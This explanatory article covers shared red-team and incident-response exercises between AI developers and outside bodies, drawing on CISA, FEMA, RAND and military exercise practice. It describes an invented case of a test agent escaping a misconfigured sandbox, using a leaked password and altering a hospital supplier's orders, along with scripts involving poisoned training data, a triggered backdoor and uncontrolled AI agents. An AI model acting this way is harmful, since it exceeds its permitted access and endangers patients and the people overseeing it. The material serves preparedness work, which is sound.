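# Shared red-team and incident-response exercises between AI developers and outside parties

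## What is a shared exercise, and what does it ask of an AI developer?

A shared exercise is a planned rehearsal or test involving at least two independent organisations. In AI exercises, one is an AI developer, a company that builds and runs AI models. The other is an outside party, meaning any organisation the developer does not control, such as a government agency, an independent evaluator, a customer or a power grid operator. The participants work through a fictional emergency together, or one side attacks the other's systems by agreement. Afterwards, they write down what went wrong and who will fix it. Armed forces and emergency services have long trained this way. AI developers adopted the practice later, and early examples include the tabletop exercises that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held with AI companies in 2024.

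Organizations exercise their plans because a plan on paper may not work. The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024), written mainly for public bodies that deal with civil emergencies, treats no plan as reliable until people have exercised it and shown it to be workable. Developers have reason to include outsiders because they would not control the whole response to a serious AI incident. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that regulators, infrastructure operators, AI companies and cloud providers would all have to act, and that none of them has authority over the whole. Developers' published safety policies deal mostly with prevention. If prevention fails, Mengesha argues, the people who must act together will hold the critical conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others reason. Mengesha relies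 more on analogies with nuclear safety and pandemic planning than on observed AI emergencies. But OpenAI's models have since escaped their test environments, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, so a failure of prevention is no longer purely theoretical.

AI companies do plenty of rehearsal without outsiders. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's teams hold preparedness exercises. Curi names no outside partner and describes planning focused on educating members of Congress. Such work may well be useful to a company, but the company cannot learn from it how a hospital would react to its call.

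### From discussion to live play

Exercises range from a conversation in a meeting room to a rehearsal with real equipment. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, distinguishes seven types in its exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). Four are discussion-based. In a seminar, experts explain plans or rules to the people who will need them, and in a workshop, participants draft a plan or an agreement. In a tabletop exercise, participants face a fictional incident, and a facilitator asks what they would do as it unfolds. A game adds rules and often several teams, so one team's decisions can change what the next one faces.

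The remaining types are operations-based, meaning that people carry out procedures or use systems instead of only describing what they would do. A drill tests a single function in a single organisation, for instance whether the engineer on night duty can cut off a model's internet access. A functional exercise runs several functions in real time. Managers give orders under pressure, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. A full-scale exercise often involves several organisations and actually moves the people and equipment.

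British planners use a coarser scale: tabletop, stress test and live play. The Cabinet Office describes the stress test as an adversarial exercise played in turns, which other organisations call a wargame. A "red cell" represents the threat and opens each turn with a problem. A "blue cell" of the bodies responsible for the response explains what it would do, with help from supporting organisations. The red cell then challenges that answer, and the exercise director decides which consequences carry over into the next turn.

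Cost and risk rise along this range. Live play is often the most expensive form, and the Cabinet Office recommends a dedicated safety team whose head can halt it. FEMA's doctrine suggests a discussion-based exercise to review a new plan and an operations-based one to assess whether responders can carry a plan out. The forms also reveal different faults. In a discussion, a developer may learn that nobody has decided who phones an affected company, but it has to make the call to learn that the number on file is dead.

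### The parts of an exercise

Planners set the objectives first, then write a scenario to fit them. An objective needs to be specific enough to measure, unlike "test our readiness." In FEMA's example, city staff send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing about it. A developer's equivalent might be that the engineer on duty reaches a security contact at the affected company within half an hour of the first alarm.

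The scenario is the sequence of fictional events that drives the players' discussion or actions. It has to be plausible, but the Cabinet Office warns against recreating real life in detail for its own sake and says it is enough that participants do not dispute the story and that it forces the right decisions. The staff who run the scenario, known as exercise control, release it through injects, which are scripted events or pieces of information with a set time. For example, a reporter might call at 10:40 and a damaged log file might arrive at 11:15. Exercise control can add or drop injects if the players move too quickly or get stuck. It also enforces the rules and can stop play. People outside the exercise who see an inject could mistake it for news of a real emergency, so planners mark most injects prominently with the word "exercise".

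The training audience is the group whose learning or performance is the purpose of the exercise. Role players play other people, such as a journalist or an infrastructure operator, and are not there to be trained. Larger exercises have a simulation cell, a group of controllers who can send messages on behalf of absent organisations. The planners usually do not play because they know the script. Evaluators watch the players and compare their actions with the objectives.

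When the exercise ends, the director or controller holds a short "hot" debrief while memories are fresh. The considered findings go into a written after-action report, which British planners call a post-exercise report. It records what happened, what went wrong and who is to fix it. The Cabinet Office believes an exercise that demonstrates a perfect plan was probably a wasted chance to test something that needed it more.

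### Finding weaknesses and practising the response

Two kinds of shared exercise matter most for AI developers. In a red-team exercise, a group with permission to act as the adversary looks for weaknesses. In an incident-response exercise, people practise dealing with something that they assume has already gone wrong. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, treats the two separately, listing collaborative red teaming and tabletop exercises as different measures. It also notes that "red teaming" has a different meaning when the target is an AI model. A red team that attacks a computer network looks for vulnerabilities, whereas one that probes a model is often trying to discover what the model can do. Its members may need little background in machine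 learning for that, so biologists and nurses, for example, can take part.

The response side follows an order of work established in computer security. NIST's *Incident Response* (2024) summarises guidance that the US standards institute has since made final (NIST, 2025). It divides the handling of each incident into detection, response and recovery. Preparation lies outside this cycle, and lessons from every stage feed back into it. An incident-response exercise typically rehearses detection, notification of those affected (the step that brings in other organisations), containment and the return to normal service.

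The older methods may not fit AI well. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that existing incident-response models do not cover the particular risks of the most advanced systems. It recommends tabletop and operational exercises on model theft, attacks that use manipulated inputs, and tampering with training. These exercises would test detection, as well as coordination between the company that provides a model and the companies that deploy it.

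A single event can combine red-team and incident-response exercises, with a red team breaking in while the defenders respond. The results still need to be assessed separately, because a list of the network's vulnerabilities doesn't show how fast anyone fixed them, and defenders can respond quickly to a scripted break-in even if the network is easy to enter.

### Evaluations, audits and real incidents

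In a model evaluation, researchers give a model tasks under set conditions and score the results to measure what it can do or tends to do. An incident-response exercise instead tests people, their procedures and the links between organisations. Red teaming a model is similar to an evaluation, except that the red team follows its own ideas, as an adversary would, rather than a fixed set of tasks.

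An auditor compares an organisation's records and practices with a standard. An audit can establish that a developer has a written shutdown procedure and that staff have read it, without showing how long a shutdown takes at night. Audits and exercises do overlap somewhat, since the Cabinet Office accepts that a large exercise can supply evidence for assurance, the confidence that something meets its requirements.

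A real incident does real damage, and there is no exercise control to pause it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has separate criteria for four parts of emergency capacity: an emergency plan that covers AI, exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, the response to actual incidents, and the reviews that follow them. A government could have a plan it has never exercised, or respond to incidents it never reviews.

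Shared exercises also differ from exchanging information about danger. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, describes information sharing as continuous, running in several directions and dependent on trust. Companies tell one another, researchers or governments about threats before anything has happened. Incident reporting starts with an event that meets a definition, and it usually runs one way, from the company to an authority, often because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the incident and recovering from it in real time. The affected developer leads and may call in outside lawyers, forensic specialists, security contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies.

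The Forum represents companies that would have to file such reports, and its brief argues for precise, limited definitions of what they must report. The distinction is useful even to readers who reject that position. As the brief warns, a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to act on the report. An authority may receive a notification that nobody on its staff knows how to handle, and an exercise can reveal that gap before a real incident. The Forum also argues that companies respond better with tested escalation procedures and existing relationships than with arrangements they make under pressure.

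### An invented incident at a hospital supplier

Suppose a developer is running an overnight test of an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. The test network should have no route to the internet, but an engineer has misconfigured it. The agent finds a server belonging to a small company that supplies dialysis materials to forty hospitals, logs in with an old leaked password and begins changing records in the ordering system.

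The supplier may well notice first. At 2:10 a.m. its night administrator sees strange logins from a cloud provider's address, with nothing in the address to suggest an AI developer is involved. The developer's monitoring shows an agent with more network traffic than usual, which an engineer might leave until morning. Neither company can tell what is happening from its own evidence.

The administrator can call the cloud provider or the national cyber agency. The developer is not on the contact list, because the supplier has never been its customer. When the developer's engineer finally works out what has happened, they have a server address but don't know the name of anyone who is awake. Somebody must also warn the hospitals, and the two companies have never discussed which of them should do it. Whether the developer owes the government a formal report depends on the legal definition of an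 incident, and any early report will go out before anyone knows the cause.

The developer can stop the agent without asking anyone, but it has no right to touch the supplier's server, even to repair it. The supplier can take the server offline, but that would cut off orders from forty hospitals. Whether the hospitals can manage until morning depends on how much stock each one has and how many patients are due for treatment, which only the hospitals know. The cloud provider can suspend the developer's account, which would stop the agent but might also wipe the temporary machines it ran on.

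The evidence on those machines is split among three companies. The developer has the record of the agent's commands, the supplier has the server's access logs, and the cloud provider has the traffic data. Somebody has to match all three to find out which orders the agent altered, but each company deletes its logs on its own schedule. The developer's lawyers may hesitate to hand over a record that reveals how the company tests unreleased models, and the supplier's lawyers may hesitate to share files that identify hospitals. If the developer rehearsed alone, its staff would practise shutting down the agent and have to guess at nearly everything else.

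### What the developer has to contribute

An exercise needs material for a believable scenario, and the developer holds much of it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a safety engineering method that traces how the controls over a system can fail. It suggests that AI companies could share the resulting loss scenarios, which are accounts of how a failure leads to harm, with government bodies for use in response plans and tabletop exercises. A developer that did so would be describing its own weak points to an outsider.

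The developer also has to send people with the authority to make decisions. If the only person allowed to suspend a model is absent, the other players will have to wait for permission and won't practise making that decision. FEMA's doctrine recommends a written extent-of-play agreement, which settles in advance how far each organisation takes part. For the hospital incident, the agreement would have to specify whether engineers touch live systems and which logs the evaluators may read.

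Candour is harder to ask for. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for competitors, and an after-action report that documents a company's failures raises the same fears. FEMA tells participants in tabletop exercises that they are deciding in a no-fault environment, but that promise does not bind a regulator or a court. Mengesha sees the incentives as a deeper obstacle, because preparedness benefits everybody a little while the burden falls on the few who must pay for standby capacity or slow their work. Firms also like to keep their options open, and declaring a response removes some of them. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file what they would do in given scenarios, with rewards for good plans and financial penalties for those who fail to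 act on them. Drills would help to keep the scenarios up to date.

### Acting out the outside party, or planning with it

There are two main ways to include the supplier's side in a rehearsal of the hospital incident. One is to script it. An agency or specialist firm writes the scenario, and a role player, acting as a frightened night administrator with few facts, phones the developer's engineer and answers questions from a prepared brief. The real supplier doesn't need to attend, and exercise control can set the pace and repeat the call for the next shift. However, the role player's answers are limited to what the writers knew.

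The other way is to design the exercises with the outside party over several years. The outsider then becomes a partner institution, an organisation with a lasting, agreed role in designing, running and evaluating a series of exercises. This is a lot to ask of a small supplier, so a hospital association or a health agency might take the role instead. FEMA's doctrine describes five kinds of planning meeting, from the first agreement on objectives to the final check, and a multi-year programme in which each exercise builds on the one before. In such meetings, someone from the supplier could mention that the ordering system also schedules the delivery vans, which a scriptwriter would not have thought to ask about. Both sides have to commit staff time every year, and the developer has to let an organisation it does not control see where its procedures fail.

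A partnership can also use scripts and role players, and most of its exercises probably will. It differs in who decides what goes into the scenario and in whether the same people come back to check that last year's faults are gone.

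## How does a scripted role-play exercise work?

Most of the work on a scripted exercise happens before the session. Once the planners have their objectives, they write a timeline of fictional events, attach questions to each event and assign roles. After the facilitated session and the debrief, somebody revises the plan that the exercise tested.

CISA's first exercise with AI companies is a convenient example because CISA later published the script. In June 2024, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the partnership through which CISA plans with companies, ran the event. Participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon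 Web Services, Nvidia and several firms that sell security for AI systems. CISA's announcement does not name Anthropic, Google or Meta, but its list of participants ends with "other leading technology firms".

### From objectives to questions

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives for this exercise and the one that followed. The organisers wanted to explore what companies and agencies could share about an incident involving an AI system and examine how companies respond when such an incident has several stages. They also wanted to find weaknesses in existing response plans and assess what governments and companies need in order to work together.

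None of these objectives sets a deadline or a standard, so a player would find it hard to fail. Under FEMA's doctrine, objectives should be more measurable, but loose ones were defensible for a first attempt. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, wanted newcomers to AI and more experienced companies to establish a common vocabulary, according to FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*. Timing how fast a company reports a "compromised model" makes little sense if the company and the agency mean different things by the phrase.

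The objectives limit the story. For example, an exercise about sharing information needs an incident in which no player starts with all the facts. The writers therefore decide what happened, then choose what evidence each player will see and when.

The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, scripted an exercise for the AI Action Summit in February 2025 that includes events hidden from the players. *AI & Cyber* (2025) is a briefing for facilitators, marked as not to be distributed to the players. Its first phase takes place in "concealed time", when attackers take up positions in the victims' systems. In one line of attack, they break in, move through the network to an AI model's training data, and poison it. They later trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that responds to a signal they have chosen. Players who see only that the model has become unreliable must work back to the cause.

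Under FEMA's doctrine, planners of larger exercises keep a master scenario events list. Each entry gives the time of an inject, who receives it and what the planners expect that person to do. These expected actions help the facilitator tell when the players have missed something and need prompting.

CISA's timeline covers 64 fictional days in three modules. In each module, the players hear what has happened and then answer questions about it. The exercise lasted four hours, so each module got little more than an hour. Some compression is unavoidable with AI incidents, because poisoned data may do no visible harm until weeks after someone tampers with it. But the players don't experience the waiting, or the strain of making many decisions in a week on too little sleep.

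A useful discussion depends on good questions, but organisers do not have to write them all themselves. CISA's *Vendor Supply Chain Compromise CTEP Situation Manual* (2024) is a template for an exercise about an attack through a supplier. It contains handling instructions on who may see the document, an overview, two modules and an appendix of additional discussion questions. It leaves blanks for the title and the sponsoring agency.

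A template won't contain the right questions for a particular company. Suppose the players at a developer learn from an inject that a customer's copy of the company's model has behaved oddly for a week. They could answer "Do you have a reporting policy?" with just a yes. It would be better to ask whom the company would tell on a Friday evening, with one odd log as evidence, and what it would leave out. To answer, the players have to name a person and decide what to withhold, and the head of security may find that the lawyer disagrees.

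Planners choose the roles based on the decisions they want to examine. Players can represent their own employers or play someone in a job they have never held. Representing an employer tests its real procedures, provided the player knows them. Assigned roles let planners include positions whose real holders would be too busy to take part.

### Sixty-four days in four hours

CISA's script starts on day 1 with a phishing alert, a warning about emails that try to trick staff into handing over passwords or opening harmful files. Companies see such alerts all the time, so they first have to decide whether this one is worth sharing. If they passed on every alert, the agencies would have too many to read, but if they waited for proof, the warning might reach other targets too late.

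The incident also involves an email filter trained on poisoned data. Such a filter learns from examples of safe and harmful messages, so an attacker who gets harmful messages labelled as safe can make it let similar ones through. Fixing this would take more than an ordinary software patch, because the company would have to find the bad examples, retrain the filter and work out who else had used the same data, which might mean telling a competitor about the problem.

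In another scenario, an engineer downloads a malicious model. Engineers often reuse models that others have put online, and some file formats can carry code that runs when somebody loads the model. A download that looks like routine research can therefore let an intruder into the company's systems. The company can search its own machines for the file, but it cannot see who else has downloaded it.

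By the end of the timeline, the players must decide what to disclose. Early disclosure would help other organisations remove the same model, but it would also reveal the breach to customers and competitors while the company's account of events may still be wrong.

Some government players joined only in the third module, having heard nothing of the first two. This put them in the position of a real agency, which learns much of what it knows about a break-in from the company that suffered it. Officials who had sat through the earlier modules would already have known about the filter and the model, and they might have filled gaps in a company's account without noticing. If the company players didn't tell the newcomers about the training data, the newcomers would have to advise other firms without knowing that the data was bad. The newcomers' questions were probably useful too, because a company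 may not know what an agency needs until somebody from the agency asks.

CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, which is standard practice for a tabletop exercise, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. The agency has since posted the first scenario on its page for the series without an after-action report, so outsiders can read the questions put to the players but not their answers.

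Romans told Axios that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at companies when an AI incident happens, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. That result is modest and believable. The companies quoted in CISA's announcement all praised the event, but participants tend to praise an event in the organizer's press release, so their comments are weak evidence of what the exercise achieved.

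In *Thoughts*, a short note, the AI security practitioner Lucas wrote that CISA had run the exercise very well and should do more, but that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve in one piece. A cloud provider and a security vendor hold different data and face different risks, and so do the Justice and Defense Departments. A single group may include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. Lucas suspected that companies might already have enough channels but consider sharing riskier than it was worth. If he is right, a better contact list will help only a little.

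Lucas also questioned whether AI security incidents are a separate category. His first impression was that existing fields, such as cybersecurity and finance, have procedures strong enough to handle AI. Participants, however, told Axios that an attack on an AI system would require a different playbook from a typical hack. The script partly supports both views, because it includes phishing, which security teams have dealt with for decades, and tracing every system that learned from a tainted dataset, which far fewer teams have had to do.

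### Two exercises and a playbook

From the start, CISA intended the exercises to shape a playbook it was preparing, a guide to who does what in an incident. The second exercise, in September 2024, simulated an incident in financial services and, according to CISA, tested a draft of the playbook. This time the players included critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their own work. A developer can often withdraw a suspect model while it investigates, but if a bank withdraws one, it may have to keep payments moving without it.

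CISA used feedback from roughly 150 participants to complete the playbook, which it published in January 2025, shortly after its end-of-year target. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA may do with that information. The exercises led to a revised plan, but whether the plan works is harder to judge, since that depends partly on the legal protection companies have when they share information and on CISA's workforce, which has since shrunk.

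The playbook excludes AI safety, which covers harm that an AI system causes through its own behaviour, even if nobody has attacked it. This boundary is hard to keep in practice. In the invented hospital incident, the supplier has suffered an ordinary intrusion, and the playbook's advice on sharing technical evidence would be useful. But the intruder is the developer's own agent, so the developer also has to answer two safety questions: why the agent acted as it did, and whether other copies might do the same. This difficulty doesn't arise in the first CISA script, where tampered data and a malicious download point to an outside attacker.

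### When everyone plays the government

RAND, an American research organisation, uses scripted games to learn what a government would need in a future crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on seven two-hour games its researchers ran between June 2025 and April 2026. The scenario, called Societal Warfare, begins with a Chinese influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI safety and lost jobs. It ends with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security.

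The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND's own researchers. RAND names no AI developer among them, though its list is not exhaustive and someone from a developer may have attended. The game had no role for a company, so by that measure these were not shared exercises between developers and outside parties.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on another scenario, explains the format. A game has 10 to 16 players and two turns, and nobody has to prepare. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. A specialist briefs the players, who discuss the courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up and then recommend one to the president. RAND asks only for "light roleplay", so a player given a cabinet post represents the interests of that post without imitating anyone who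 has held it.

The scenario in that report is called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, the United States is under a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. RAND ran the scenario four times with different people, had notetakers record the discussions, and looked for issues that came up repeatedly.

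Repeating the exercise with four groups guards against one forceful player shaping the result, but all four groups used the same script. Smith and colleagues report that players badly wanted rapid attribution, a reliable finding of who was behind the attack. This is unsurprising because the script does not reveal the attacker's identity during the first turn. Their more informative finding is that players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so a wrong guess in the first days could commit a government to the wrong policy.

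Players in the Robot Insurgency games also noticed that most AI expertise sits in private companies, and that the government might need partnerships with AI laboratories to analyse a hostile model. The Societal Warfare report recommends forming such partnerships before a crisis. People playing officials can discover that they need a developer's help, but they can't learn from one another what the developer's lawyers would let it hand over.

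The wider series has drawn in more people from industry. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, with technologists and industry leaders among the players. The games took more than 1,400 player hours in total, with about 13 people in each game. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten more exercises about biological threats created with AI, with 119 officials, analysts and subject specialists taking part. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. An executive may well learn from joining one of these games, but the game doesn't test the company's own procedures unless they are part of it.

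### What AI companies rehearse in private

The private planning that Curi reported in October 2026 starts from a similar catastrophe. Executives at AI companies expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access or even power and water. A swarm of AI agents might break out of a company's internal test environment, or an attacker might find an unexpected use for a model already on the market. Many industry insiders thought a major event would come within six to 12 months, but OpenAI's spokesperson said the company did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

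Much of the planning Curi describes concerns politics. The planners assumed that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move fast to shut down AI. Executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would seek after a disaster. The planning involved red-teaming for worst cases, but neither company has published a script, so it is unclear whether anybody works through a timeline or revises a plan afterwards.

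### Saying and doing

A tabletop exercise can expose unclear procedures and missing contacts, but it can't show whether people would act as they say. A player who promises to call CISA within the hour risks nothing by saying so. In a real breach, the same person may have a lawyer advising silence and a chief executive who wants to wait another day. Lucas's suspicion about the perceived risks of sharing is relevant here, because a fictional incident removes most of those risks. The exercise will tend to make companies look more open than they would be. It will also tend to make them look faster, because a player can order a filter retrained in one sentence.

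Scripts also work poorly when players do something unexpected. If the players spot the poisoned filter on day 1, the script still calls for a malicious download later, so the facilitator may have to find a reason to discount their success. Controllers did something similar in Millennium Challenge 2002, a much larger US military war game, when they refloated ships that the opposing side had sunk. A script that allows for several outcomes is fairer to the players, but it takes more work to write and still covers only the outcomes its writers thought of.

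Running an exercise many times can reveal patterns. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-play about possible AI futures, that facilitators oversaw during four years. The patterns they noticed included the destabilising effect of races to build AI and the difficulty of reconciling corporate with national interests. These patterns are worth knowing, but the facilitators' impressions alone can't show whether one group of players did better than another. Planners would need an agreed scoring method to make that comparison.

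A facilitator can bring players' answers closer to what their organizations would actually do by asking for details. When a player says that the company would send its logs to the agency the same day, the facilitator can ask to see the procedure that permits it and the name of the person who signs off. If there is no such person, the exercise has found a problem the company can fix within a week. If there is, the planners can call that person without warning and ask for a harmless set of real logs.

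## How do partner institutions design exercises together over years?

Armed forces have formed lasting exercise partnerships with the civilian organisations they meet in wars and disasters, including foreign ministries, police forces and aid agencies. Planning an exercise together takes far longer than scripting a single afternoon. The planners of VIKING 22, a Swedish-led exercise, needed more than two years, while CISA held its two AI exercises three months apart.

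Civilians can also attend a military exercise without having any say in it. In *Exercise Control as a Civilian*, the Australian Civil-Military Centre, a government body, gives two reasons for inviting them. One is to help train the military. A diplomat might attend so that officers can learn what an embassy does in a crisis and what it has the authority to decide. The other is to train the civilians themselves, in which case the exercise has to give the diplomat hard decisions too. An exercise can lean towards either aim, depending on its type, the number of civilians and how experienced they are.

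In the invented hospital incident, the supplier's night administrator would be a training tool if she took part only so that the developer's engineers could practise an awkward phone call. She would join the training audience if the exercise also covered her own decisions, such as when to take the ordering system offline and which hospitals to warn first. A supplier whose staff only ever serve as training tools has little reason to return, since it gives up their time to improve another company's response.

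### How the partners divide the work

Partners usually want an agreement that will outlast any one exercise. Twenty-four non-governmental organisations, think tanks and ministries founded the Common Effort Community in May 2015 with 1 German-Netherlands Corps, a NATO headquarters in Münster. Members committed to practising together and sharing what they knew, according to the Federal Academy for Security Policy's *The inception of a learning community* (2015).

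Such an agreement can let the partners keep some distance from each other. On a panel before the signing, Florian Westphal, the director of Doctors Without Borders Germany, said his organisation interacted with the military but could not work exclusively with it, because the organisation had to remain neutral in a conflict. An independent evaluator of AI models may similarly worry about looking too close to a developer.

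Most of the exercises that the Australian centre describes take 12 to 24 months to prepare. Planners hold an initial, a middle and a final conference, plus another to write the list of scenario events. Each lasts three to five days, so an agency that sends one official to all four spends 12 to 20 working days before the exercise begins. The official may also have to fly to Brisbane or Honolulu.

*NATO's Exercise Process* (Whorton, 2025) describes the order of decisions at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, where Whorton was head of exercise planning. Commanders first confirm the participants, the resources and the broad aims. They then agree on responsibilities and specific objectives, and the planners work out the details only after that. The order matters because adding a participant or a new idea late in the process may force the planners to discard finished work.

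Each partner brings its own objectives. In an Australian exercise, a naval task group might need to qualify for beach landings, while diplomats want to practise evacuating citizens before the fighting starts. The planners can write a scenario that includes both, but they can't add objectives indefinitely. Whorton warns that an exercise without focus will meet its objectives "in name only".

The partners next write the background to the crisis. In Australia, working groups contribute sections on politics, military movements and other subjects, and the armed forces edit them to keep dates and events consistent. Exercise control sometimes releases this history to the players in stages, beginning up to six months before the exercise, and the players start planning from it.

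Civilians also work in exercise control, where the partners negotiate over injects. Suppose the civilian controllers want an inject in which terrorists kidnap an Australian family, so that consular staff can practise handling such a case. The special forces players would probably try to rescue the family, and the cyber players would try to trace the kidnappers' messages. The Australian Civil-Military Centre says that if neither task fits those players' objectives, the civilians may have to drop the kidnapping or negotiate a version everyone can use.

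Ideally, the controllers write injects in advance for only the first three days. After that, they respond to what the players do, so surprising decisions cause less trouble than they would with a fixed script. The controllers still steer the exercise, though. If military players ignore evidence of war crimes, the controllers can send a cable from "headquarters" ordering them to protect the site and record the evidence. The players then get the practice the planners intended, but nobody finds out what would have happened if they had kept ignoring the evidence.

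### Common Effort in Münster

The Common Effort Community grew out of an earlier project. When 1 German-Netherlands Corps returned from Afghanistan in early 2010, its staff wanted to work better with civilians. *Project Common Effort* (Offermans and Brosky, 2011) describes how officers usually chose the objectives and wrote the script for military exercises before inviting civilian organisations, which gained little and went their own way afterwards. Possible partners raised this objection almost as soon as the corps approached them. They had few staff to spare and already received invitations from every level of the armed forces.

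Offermans worked at the Dutch foreign ministry and Brosky at the corps, so they were writing about their own employers' project, but their account is frank about its difficulties. The organisers managed to bring the partners together only through personal contacts. They then needed a chair for the first meeting, in November 2010, and asked Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, to do it as a neutral party. The Dutch and German foreign ministries chaired later meetings, which made it clear to the other partners that the project no longer belonged to the soldiers.

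Besides the corps and the two foreign ministries, the partners included the Dutch police, the German federal police, the UN refugee agency and several charities. They prepared the exercise over ten months, starting from an existing NATO scenario about a fictional country. They found that it lacked much of what civilians would know by the time foreign troops arrived. Aid projects would have been running for years, diplomats would have sent home reports on regional politics, and charities would have known the area well. Military writers working alone could easily have missed this history because so much of it took place before any soldiers were there. The partners also added their own training objectives and changed the command structure so that NATO would lead the mission for a year before handing it to the United Nations.

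The partners then spent three days analysing the causes of the fictional conflict and agreeing on an overall design for the mission. Within that design, each organisation wrote its own plan. They wanted at least to avoid harm, and hoped to harmonise the plans later. The partners presented their plans to one another in Berlin in September 2011, the same month as the exercise. The project ended with four days of play, according to Clingendael's *Taking the comprehensive approach beyond the Afghanistan experience* (2012).

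About 500 people took part in the exercise, including 150 civilians from more than 30 organisations, Mike Anderson writes in *Cooperate and Graduate; Interagency Advancements*, from the US military's European Command (EUCOM). Anderson, a EUCOM official, said his directorate set up a mock American embassy team with staff from the State Department, the Defense Department and the US development agency, so some players had roles close to their real jobs. He praised the organisers for involving everyone from the design stage onwards, although he had worked on the preparations himself.

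The long preparation was hardest on the smaller partners. A military headquarters employs people to train every day, but the civilian organisations had no such staff, and their people had as much work as they could handle. Officers naturally took over the work, and the more they took over, the less the exercise belonged to everyone. Offermans and Brosky also report that cultural differences became clear only after intensive work had made people less polite. This is a good argument for a long partnership, because people who meet for a single afternoon may never notice those differences.

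Four research bodies evaluated the project together. Two concentrated on the corps, while Clingendael and a German institute looked at the political and strategic level. Two of the four had also helped run the project. Clingendael chaired the first meeting, and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, supported the planning conference. Evaluators who have helped run a project understand what the partners were trying to do, but they are less independent than outsiders who first see the exercise on the day.

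### Judging how well people cooperated

Evaluators may use a survey to find out what made people cooperate. Suppose participants whose leaders stressed contact with other organisations also report more cooperative behaviour, with a correlation of .6. A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Squaring .6 gives .36, so a little over a third of the variation in one set of answers goes with variation in the other. With a hundred or more respondents, a correlation that strong would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

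The cause of the link would be much harder to establish. Leaders' encouragement may have led staff to contact outsiders more, but staff who already dealt with outsiders may also have noticed the encouragement more. Some jobs require outside contact, and a liaison officer would probably score high on both questions whoever was in charge. Asking the same person both questions at once is also a problem, because someone in a good mood about the exercise may give generous answers to both. To test whether encouragement increases contact, organisers could randomly assign some team leaders to stress outside contact and have observers count how often each team made it.

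Cooperation can also depend too heavily on personal relationships. In Common Effort, only a select part of the headquarters dealt with the civilian partners, and Offermans and Brosky warned that without commitment from leaders, cooperation would not get beyond personal contacts. People who have spent months in working groups with officers know whom to ask. They may see little reason to go through a liaison centre, the headquarters' official point of contact for civilians, especially if its staff can pass on questions but have no authority to answer them.

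Direct contact is faster, but it leaves other people out. If a charity worker tells one officer that a road is unsafe, the rest of the headquarters may not hear about it, and a newcomer who knows nobody still needs the centre. An AI developer that gives outsiders a single emergency address could expect those who already have an engineer's phone number to call the engineer instead, and it would need a way to record what they said.

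The partnership continued after the exercise, but since 2021 it has concentrated on threats closer to home, including attacks on critical infrastructure. By 2022 its events involved about 60 civilian and military organisations, according to 1 German-Netherlands Corps' *Resilience does not have a phone number* (2022). Airbus and the port authorities of Hamburg and Rotterdam joined at a conference that year, where participants were still asking whom to call in a crisis.

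### Nine VIKING exercises

Sweden and the United States started the VIKING series in 1999. It began as a military exercise and later expanded to include the United Nations and humanitarian organisations, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' *Viking 22* (2022). By 2022, nine exercises had trained more than 25,000 soldiers, police officers and civilians, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' final report on that year's event (2022). The series operates under a standing memorandum between the two countries on training and simulation.

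VIKING is close to what FEMA calls a functional exercise. Participants work in headquarters as they would on a real mission, while computers simulate the units they command. The controllers of the 2018 exercise ran a television news channel and a daily newspaper inside the game, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' *Welcome to Viking 18* (2018). In 2022 the staffs directed more than 50,000 fictional personnel in a failing state where a NATO force and a UN mission had to work side by side.

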